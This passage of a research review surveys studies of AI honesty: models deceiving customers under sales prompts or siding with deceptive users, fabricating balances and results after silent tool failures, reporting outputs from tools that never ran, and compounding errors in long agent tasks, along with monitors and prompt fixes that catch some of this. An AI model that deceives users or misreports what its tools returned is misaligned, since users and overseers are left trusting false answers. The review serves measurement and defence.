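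They also tried adjusting the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. This made the salesperson more honest and worse at selling, but it produced better combinations of honesty and sales than rewriting the prompt did. On a general knowledge exam, the same kind of adjustment lowered the model's accuracy from 61.3% to between 59% and 60%. Operators who use a model through a company's interface generally can't change its activations, so they can only change the prompt.

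The experiment is simple, with a small model and no real customers. Deception without an instruction to deceive also appears in larger tests, at rates that depend heavily on the model and the test. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a monitor flagged 52% to 64% of DeepSeek-R1's responses as deceptive, although the prompts didn't tell the model to deceive. For the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rate was about 5% on one dataset and 26% to 31% on another.

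*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software tasks. They misled the user in 50% of tasks with conflicting requirements, and went along with the user in 64% of tasks where the user openly aimed to deceive. Claude Opus 4.8's rates were only 3% and 0%. A language model judged the responses, and tasks designed to create a conflict probably produce far more deception than ordinary work. But Claude's low rates suggest that a model can handle such conflicts without misleading anyone.

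### Short answers and confident users

Most operators have no reason to deceive anyone, so unintended side effects of system prompts probably reach more users than deliberate misuse does. Operators often ask for short answers because they are cheaper and easier to read. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this request on 17 models that were current in early 2025.

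One test used 876 questions based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish. A model passed if it rejected the premise or at least didn't repeat the satirical claim as fact. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election. A failed answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders. Some system prompts only told the model to answer questions, and others told it to answer briefly or in a few words.

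The brief instructions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, by up to 20%, probably because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. A model can answer "Italy" in one word, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that no such plan exists.

The test measures whether models go along with false premises, so it doesn't show that brevity causes errors on ordinary questions such as the year of a battle. The published counts also suggest that each question came with only one kind of prompt, so the comparison is between two different sets of about 440 questions. At that size, one set could easily be several points harder than the other by chance, which would affect all 17 models at once. This may explain some of the smaller drops, but not the largest ones.

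The user's tone also matters. Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models 580 false or controversial claims, worded with varying confidence, from "could it be true that" to a firm statement of belief. Ten of the models were significantly worse, by up to 15%, at debunking claims that the user seemed confident about. An operator can't control how confident users sound, and a test with neutrally worded questions wouldn't detect the effect.

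Models that were unaffected by one kind of pressure were often affected by the other. All three Claude models in the study did significantly worse when instructed to be brief, but not when users were confident. The reverse was true of Qwen 2.5 Max and GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect in either test.

These models are old, and none of them was a reasoning model. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, Giskard, added models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The reasoning models were better at debunking claims that users stated explicitly. They were no better at resisting leading questions with a false premise, the kind of question on which brevity made answers worse. The follow-up doesn't report new figures for brevity, so it is unclear whether current models still have this weakness.

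### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Models can make new errors even when they are instructed to be truthful. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights tens of thousands of trivia questions, six times each, and counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct. They then asked the known questions again with one of several kinds of text before the question.

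Some of these texts were requests for complete accuracy. Others were written in the voice of a hesitant user or followed standard advice on writing prompts. The strangest was a misspelled story about two students, in which the weaker student answers the questions and needs only half marks to pass. The table shows, for two of these texts, how often a model got a known fact wrong.

| Model | Questions | Told to be truthful | Student story |
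| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 12.3% |

The rates ranged from about 4% to 14% across all the texts. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be meticulously accurate.

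The small gap between the two columns is more surprising than the rates themselves. If the prompt's content were the main cause, a story that gives permission to fail should cause many more errors than a request for the truth. Most of the errors seem to come from changing the prompt at all. The format may be part of the cause, because the original questions came with three worked examples and the later ones with only one. Simhi and colleagues don't report a test that changes only the number of examples, so their figures may overstate the effect of the wording.

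Different kinds of text also caused errors on mostly different questions, with any two kinds sharing only 29% to 47% of the affected questions. An operator who rewrites a prompt may therefore fix some answers and break others without changing the average score much, as can happen when a company compresses a model.

The models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, so a filter that blocks only uncertain answers would miss them. To check that the models had stored the facts, the researchers shifted the models' activations towards patterns associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the models had never got right. The difference supports their account, though most errors of both kinds remained.

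The models were small, and the added text was in the prompt rather than in a separate system prompt. A large model trained to follow system prompts may be more stable.

### "Don't make it up"

Operators often try to prevent fabrication by telling the model not to make anything up. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested such an instruction on four models by planting invented facts in a condensed version of Balzac's novels. Each 30-question quiz asked for some facts stated in the text, some conclusions that followed from it, and some information it didn't contain. The text's length ranged from a tenth of each model's maximum input to the full maximum, and the planted facts appeared at ten depths.

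The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer if the text didn't state one. The strict prompt also told it to answer "not mentioned" if the information was absent, and not to make anything up. In each table cell, the first figure is for the standard prompt and the second is for the strict one.

| Model | Stated facts correct | Inferences correct | Absent facts not invented |
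| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |

The strict prompt made almost no difference to Gemini or Claude. DeepSeek fabricated less with almost no loss of accuracy. Only GPT-5 mini showed the trade-off that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call a "safety tax". It fabricated much less but also missed more of what the text contained. At its full context length of 272,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences.

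The standard prompt is biased toward answering because it requests an answer and gives the model no approved way to report that the text has none. A system prompt that instructs a chatbot always to answer has a similar bias. With the standard prompt, the models invented answers for 13% to 26% of the facts absent from the text. Some of the strict prompt's benefit may therefore come from permission to abstain, and a prompt that gave only that permission might work as well.

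A second experiment spread ten facts through a text of the maximum length in nine different patterns. When the facts clustered around the middle in a bell curve, GPT-5 mini found 60% of them with the standard prompt and none with the strict one. However, each result comes from a single quiz, in which the model answers all 30 questions in one reply. With the strict prompt, it also scored zero on inferences and 100% on absent facts, the same scores it would get by replying "not mentioned" to every question. The paper's significance calculation for a similar collapse treats the ten answers as independent, so it greatly overstates how certain the result is. The averages in the table are much more reliable because they come from 100 quizzes per prompt.

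### Is the trade worth it?

Whether a strict prompt helps depends on how often users ask for facts that aren't in the text. Averaged over all context lengths, GPT-5 mini with a strict prompt made about 16 fewer fabrications per 100 questions about absent facts, but gave about 5 fewer correct answers per 100 questions that the text could answer. If one question in 20 asks for an absent fact, the prompt would lead to about 0.8 fewer fabrications and 4.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. That is about six correct answers lost for each fabrication avoided, or about 21 at the model's full context length.

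A law firm might accept giving up six correct answers to avoid one fabrication, because it could lose a case over an invented clause. A shop that answers questions about opening hours probably wouldn't. If a quarter of the questions had no answer in the text, the strict prompt would remove about as many fabrications as correct answers. The choice is easy with DeepSeek, which lost almost no correct answers on average under the strict prompt.

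Ideally, a model given a strict prompt would abstain only where its answer was likely to be wrong. A higher penalty for wrong answers should have this effect, as in the scoring rule at the start of this report. DeepSeek came fairly close to this ideal, but GPT-5 mini replied "not mentioned" too readily when the text was long.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a softer instruction, which asks for accuracy without demanding a refusal, would lose fewer correct answers and allow more fabrications, but they didn't test one. An operator can test this by running the same prompt on two sets of questions about its own documents, one with answers in the text and one without.

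## What does a model report when its tools fail?

Models usually report a failure honestly when a tool returns an error message. They are less reliable when the tool reports success but the data is missing, unreadable or incomplete. In one test, a model gave no dishonest answers after error messages, but 19% of its answers were dishonest when a tool failed without one. Some models also report results from tools that never ran, although the software around the model causes much of this problem.

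### From the request to the answer

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot for an account balance. The operator has given the model each tool's name, purpose and parameters. The model writes a request that names a tool and an account number. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, runs the requested tool. The tool returns a short text, typically with a status ("ok" or "error") and some data. The harness adds this text to the model's context, and the model writes its answer.

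The model may answer without requesting a tool, the harness may never run the request, or the request itself may be faulty. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined requests from an older open model and found five kinds of fault: missing parameters, restrictions the user hadn't asked for, invented parameter names, wrong formats, and values that didn't fit the task. An invented name stops the tool from running, so the failure is visible. A value that doesn't fit the task can be more dangerous. If the user asks about Australia and the model requests data for the US, the tool runs normally and returns facts about the wrong country.

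In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) took the first tool request a model wrote and replaced one value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75%. In the runs where no request returned an error, it rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was for the wrong value and ask again.

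In the remaining cases, the request is correct but the tool fails. The tool may signal the failure with an error message, or it may return a status of "ok" with no usable data.

### Four answers to a question about a bank balance

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a tool returns the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!" instead of a balance. They sort the model's possible answers into four kinds.

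- In an honest report, the model gives no balance and explains that the account service returned something unreadable.
- In a hedged answer, it passes on "#Zx!!" but warns that the value may be corrupted.
- In a refusal with a false reason, it responds that it has no access to account balances. The reason is false because providing balances is exactly what the tool is for.
- In a fabrication, it gives a balance of $4,182.30, or presents "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning.

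If the model honestly reports the failure, the customer knows to try again later. A false reason may make the customer give up, even though the service might work a minute later. An invented balance is the most harmful because nothing about it looks wrong.

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and false reasons as dishonest, whether or not the model intended to deceive. The grader found only one hedged answer in 5,111 responses. When models relayed a bad value, they almost never added a warning.

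### Failures with and without an error message

The benchmark has 1,024 questions about 16 fictional systems, including banking, flights and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool could provide. The harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying couldn't help. The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The main analysis covers 688 of the questions. In the other 336, the user asked for something the tool didn't offer, so a refusal that gave that reason would have been accurate.

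When the system prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses (97 of 688) were dishonest. All but one of these were fabrications. The table shows the dishonest share for each kind of failure, with and without that instruction.

| What the tool returned | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Status "ok"** | | |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
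| Unreadable value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| **Status "error"** | | |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 86 responses, so a gap of a few points between two rows could be chance, but the difference between signalled and unsignalled failures is too large for that. With the instruction, the model was dishonest in none of 172 responses when the failure came with an error message and in 97 of 516 (19%) when it didn't.

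The 45.3% figure probably exaggerates the harm. An answer like "the balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication under the study's definition, but few people would mistake it for a balance. Redacted and unreadable values account for 59 of the 97 dishonest responses, and Sethi and colleagues don't report how many of these only repeated the bad value and how many invented a new one. The failures with outdated, missing or empty data may be more worrying despite their lower rates, because a customer can't tell that a balance is from last month, or that a balance of zero means the tool found nothing.

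When the main comparison was repeated on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the instruction to rely on the tool raised the fabrication rate of all three by 6 to 17 percentage points. The smaller models fabricated more. For the main model, a more strongly worded instruction gave a rate of 12.1%, slightly lower than with the original, so the wording matters less than one might expect.

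The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the main model, and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. In a sample of only 30 answers, checked by one annotator, the grader agreed with the annotator on 94% of the relevant ones. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a biased grader would be unlikely to produce such a sharp difference between failures with and without an error message.

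Many companies build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that includes its own system prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for handling a tool failure. When they tested three of the prompts, the dishonesty rates were 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI. CrewAI's prompt has the most strongly worded requirement to give a final answer, which may explain its higher rate. The smolagents result is only roughly comparable with the other two, because the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler procedure and a different set of questions.

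### When the data look complete

An unreadable value gives the model a chance to notice the problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) also tested failures that leave plausible data behind. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each of which needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault, and every task had another route to the right answer. An agent could therefore recover, report that it couldn't get the data, or state a wrong answer as fact, which the study counts as fabrication.

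The table shows the results of 2,100 runs with an injected fault.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

A model's ability to work around a tool failure seems partly separate from its honesty about failing. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. Haiku fabricated in about half of the runs where it didn't reach the right answer, while Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, did so in only about a third of its own.

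Agents fabricated most often when a fault silently removed part of the data. They did so in 38.3% of those runs, compared with 6% to 16% for each of the other faults. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

Calling this fabrication is a little harsh. The agent correctly added up the rows it had, and a person who received half a spreadsheet with no sign of missing rows might make the same mistake. For some web requests, the fault apparently changed the numbers instead of removing rows, which would be even harder to detect. But the user still gets a false total, and the 38.3% may understate the risk, because the agent received intact data in about 100 of the 324 runs with this fault. In those runs, the fault either never took effect or changed nothing.

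### Accepting bad data at first sight

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate because of what they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, doesn't check or repeat the call, and builds its answer on them. This explanation is simpler than the idea that agents fabricate after many failed attempts, when they are running out of steps.

They found that agents fabricated in 7% of runs with at least three retries of a failing call, and in 21% of runs with one retry or none. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the retry count includes only calls that failed visibly. Truncated data, the worst fault, never cause a visible failure, so runs with that fault automatically fall in the low-retry group.

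A second experiment is much more convincing because the researchers changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 20% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16% when they received a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek's rate was 25% with partial data and zero with the unavailable-data message. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated at nearly the same rate in both cases (37% and 33%), so a weak model may fabricate even when the failure is obvious.

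The 16% fabrication rate seems to conflict with the zero that Sethi and colleagues found after error messages. Part of the reason is probably that Kaynar's agents had several more steps after the failure, in which they could look for the data elsewhere and make a new mistake. The study counts any wrong value as a fabrication and doesn't report how often the agents gave wrong answers in runs without a fault. After a locked database, which often works on the next try, they fabricated in only 6% of runs, so ordinary mistakes probably explain some of the 16% but not most of it.

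Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model, but their evidence is fairly thin. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, and both figures depend on which faults and which four models they chose.

Written reasoning helped agents catch bad data. When agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% because the agents gave false answers where they had previously admitted failure. With truncated data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. An agent that writes "this result looks incomplete" before its next step can act on that observation. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money might not notice the increase in fabrication from the success rate alone.

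### Results from tools that never ran

Gurram also counted how often agents reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The agents had simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B never did this. GPT-4.1 mini did it in 11% of runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 38.5% and Hermes 3 8B, a small open model, in 42.5%. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule that detected fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

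The harness caused most of the missing tool results. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model got no tool result, the model had written its request and final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request, so the answer contained the model's prediction of what the tool would return. A different interface can greatly change how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in method for requesting tools.

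In a small pilot, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 11.6% of tasks with real tools, such as web search, and in 13.8% of tasks with simulated ones, so the use of simulated tools doesn't seem to explain this behavior. Some of those answers may have been correct from memory, since the pilot counted them whether or not they were false.

Answers that describe a plausible result from a tool that never ran are easy to miss. In checkable runs without an injected error, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool 94% of the time. A crude scoring method that looks for words from the expected answer still marked 63% of its answers correct, while Gurram's program, which checks the calls and the returned values, accepted 5.6%. In a sample of 100 runs, the majority of three human annotators accepted eight such answers. The annotators could compare the answers only with a description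 of the task, not with the data the tool would have returned.

Language-model graders had the same problem. Three of them, given only the task descriptions, estimated that a wrong value in the first request raised the error rate by 2.5 points, while the program measured 22 points. This is less of a concern for the other two studies, because Sethi's grader had the tool's output and Kaynar's had the correct answer.

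Gurram has revised the study since it first appeared in April 2026 and withdrawn several claims, some of which depended on these unreliable graders. These withdrawals make the current version more trustworthy, but most of the models tested are old, and the rates apply only to this harness.

### How newer models handle a missing tool

OpenAI has tested newer models by giving them a task that would normally need a web search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting how often the final message doesn't say so. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this about 10 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna omitted it nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

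These ratios suggest a real improvement, but they don't show how often the newer models fail. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and OpenAI gives the rates only in charts. OpenAI also ran these tests, like its other false-report tests, without its products' standard developer prompt, so users may see fewer failures.

Anthropic has a similar test, with prompts that require a tool the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier models often invented both a tool call and its result, which they presented as real. Mythos Preview instead reported that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

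An older model invented results for three quarters of such prompts, compared with Sethi's 14%, but the tests differ. Anthropic's provides no tool and no returned text, so the model has to recognise by itself that it can't do what the user wants. In both companies' tests, the tool is plainly absent. Neither covers a tool that works but returns half the data, which was the hardest case for every agent in Kaynar's study, including DeepSeek-V4.

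### How often would this happen in use?

Injected faults show how a model responds to a failure but not how often failures occur. Sethi and colleagues used each of their eight failures equally often, so a quarter of the failures came with an error message. The 14.1% rate of dishonest answers depends on that choice. If nine in ten real failures came with an error message, about 1.9% of failures would lead to a dishonest answer at the rates in the study. If one tool call in 100 failed, that would be about two dishonest answers per 10,000 calls.

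An operator can't easily measure how often each kind of tool failure happens. Error messages can be counted in the logs, but a tool that returns "ok" with half the data logs no error. Operators are therefore least likely to know about the failures that cause the most false answers.

Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside tests. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports from users of Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the model invented tool output, and even an instruction from the user, after part of a batch of calls had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. This resembles the unsignalled failures in the experiments. Bug reports can't show how often this happens. ChatGPT traffic also contains pretended searches, which a later section covers.

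### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a few lines to the system prompt. The lines require the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and list what counts as a failure, such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text.

The status-line prompt cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%, or from 97 to 6 of 688. Compared question by question, 92 responses improved and one got worse. Two weaker remedies, which told the model to check the data but gave it no approved alternative to answering, cut the rate to 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need a named failure state they can report instead of an answer. That is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that some models invent fewer answers when the prompt allows "not mentioned". But the status-line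 prompt also describes the failures in detail, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from that of the status line.

The remedy worked less well with the frameworks' prompts. It reduced dishonesty from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI (on half of the fictional systems), from 13.4% to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% for smolagents.

The benchmark also contains no working tool calls, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. Under a strict prompt, GPT-5 mini reported missing information too readily, and a status line could have the same effect. An operator should also count how often the model reports a failure when the tool has worked.

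The failures listed in the prompt closely match those in the benchmark, so the line may help less with unlisted problems. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar limit with a shorter instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values. The instruction lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the agent lacked permission to read a file. With truncated data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%; the instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed that data are missing.

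Even an imperfect status line is useful because ordinary software can read it. When the model wrote "FAILED", its answer was an honest report more than 99% of the time, but it fabricated in 46% to 49% of responses when it left the line out. A harness could hold back any answer that lacks the line.

### Checking answers against tool results

Another approach is to compare the finished answer with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that does this mostly with ordinary code. It rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool result, and it recalculates simple totals and averages from the rows the agent received. If the answer contains nothing to check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate it. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once. The same language model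 also tracks the agent's steps after an error and can suggest what to do next.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from the monitor's suggestions, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. The monitor also made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps. Claude Haiku benefited least, as its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

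The code mattered because an early version, which asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The model was guessing because it had no way to check the answers.

The monitor also did little against truncated data, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts checking an agent's steps only after an error, and in 224 of 324 runs it never acted. Checking the final answer didn't help much either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

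Gurram tested a cheaper monitor that withholds an answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. For GPT-4o mini, it lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 56% to 33%, but it withheld a third of all answers. Any monitor that withholds many answers will lower this share, so the useful comparison is with withholding the same number at random, which would have lowered it to 37%. When Gurram rescored the runs with the more reliable program, the monitor caught fewer wrong answers than random withholding would have.

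### Fixing the tool or the harness

Models handle error messages well, so a harness could detect failures that come without one and add a message before the model sees the result. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. A redacted placeholder or an unreadable number would be easy to detect. An empty result is harder because it may be correct, as when a customer has no orders. To detect truncated data, the harness would need to know how much data to expect. For example, a database tool could return the number of matching rows along with the rows, so that a simple program could detect when half of them were missing.

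Changing the harness is a more direct way to keep a model from reporting results from tools that never ran. The harness can stop the model's output as soon as the model has written a tool request, or reject a final answer that comes with a request the harness hasn't carried out. Gurram expects either change to remove many of the fabrications in the study.

Sometimes an agent can fix the failure on its own. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped their agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek's success rate on tasks with a locked file rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's reached only 4.2%. But outside a test, someone may have locked the file on purpose, in which case it would be better for the agent to report honestly that it couldn't read the file.

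## Do errors build up as an agent works for longer?

Errors build up over long tasks, but not at a steady rate. The build-up slows when agents repair some of their mistakes and speeds up when they repeat others or make new ones because of them. In the largest test of repeated editing, the best models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the documents' content after 20 edits. Most of the evidence is about wrong steps or failed tasks, and only a little is about false statements.

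### The arithmetic of independent steps

Suppose an agent does each step correctly with probability p, and no step affects any other. The chance that it completes n steps without an error is then p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps until the chance falls to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
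| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from setting p^n to 0.5 and taking logarithms, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests with short questions understate progress. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% gains less than a point on such a test but can do far longer tasks.

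The formula gives the chance of making no errors. That is the right measure for a chain of calculations in which each result feeds the next, but it is too strict for most other work. A research report with 100 claims, each 99% likely to be true, would contain one false claim on average, and the other 99 would still be useful.

The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time on 99 routine steps and 50% of the time on one hard step will get all 100 right about half the time. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, for which the formula gives a 60% chance of getting every step right.

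The other assumptions are that agents never recover from an error and that one error doesn't lead to another. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked both on 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They counted a step as an error if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and took the task off any path to a solution. After a first error, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs.

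Recovery varied with the kind of work. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, while computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error that the agent's own reasoning missed. That is plausible, though the two sets of tasks probably also differ in difficulty. Feedback also has to reach the agent that needs it. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), agents that did their own browsing still answered 73% of questions correctly when they hit a blocked web page. When they had delegated the browsing and saw only the final response, they answered 52% to 54% of such questions correctly.

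Checking an agent's work with another model is difficult. When six leading models were asked to find the first mistake in a run, each succeeded in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained to find such mistakes did better. Using it to pick the best of several attempts at each task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a computer-use test and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test.

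Errors also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

This conclusion is too strong, because hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent gets 50% of steps wrong on 5% of its tasks and 1% of steps wrong on the rest, and no error affects later steps. About 37% of the steps after an error would then be wrong, compared with 2% of the steps after a correct one, which is close to the software figures. Even if errors do cause all of the difference, they multiply the overall error rate by less than "11 to 14 times", because most steps follow a correct one. If a step's chance of being wrong depended only on the previous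 step, cascades would raise the overall error rate from 3.0% to 4.8% in software engineering and from 5.3% to 11% in computer use.

### Planting errors in the history

Testing whether errors cause further errors requires inserting some on purpose, which Sinha and colleagues did in a very simple task. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning.

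All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the seven models tested, Qwen3 32B, had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give roughly that chance, and the model's first-turn accuracy was well above 95.5%. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so a wrong total didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

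The decline had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. When the history is entirely correct, any drop since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as they add errors must come from the errors, because the length stays the same.

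Both effects appeared. Length reduced accuracy much less in larger models, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to continue a text in the way that fits it best, which is also how models pick up a task from a few examples. A history full of wrong sums therefore acts as a set of examples to follow. Larger models are better at following examples, so there is no reason to expect size to help.

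When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, with their thinking mode on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than the most natural continuation. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fairly fresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. Removing earlier turns from the context also made models without a thinking mode less likely to repeat the pattern of their past errors, which fits it too. Telling those models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

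Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks within a single turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. When models used reasoning, the most numbers they could add with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900.

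The experiment is convincing evidence of cause because it varied only the planted errors. It is weaker evidence about agents in use, because the task is artificial and the errors are wrong sums rather than false claims about the world. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so this form of self-conditioning may also affect them less than it affected the models in the main test.

### Carried values and copied answers

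An early mistake can also make later statements false without causing any new mistakes. If an agent writes down the wrong population of a city in step 5 and uses it correctly in the next 50 steps, every figure it derives from that population will be wrong.

Serval measured error build-up in the October 2026 study of Qwen3-8B, in which irrelevant text before each record disrupted a running count. The model worked through 400 records without a thinking mode, and for each one it wrote the count, copied a code and added two numbers. It made no counting errors without the added text, so Serval introduced one in new runs of 200 records. About halfway through each run, Serval raised the count in one of the model's earlier lines by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it.

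The same thing happened when the irrelevant text caused the error. The first wrong count came after about 140 steps on average, and almost every line after it was wrong too, so 63% of all lines had a false count. Counting every false statement would therefore give a much higher error rate than counting only new mistakes, of which there was about one per run.

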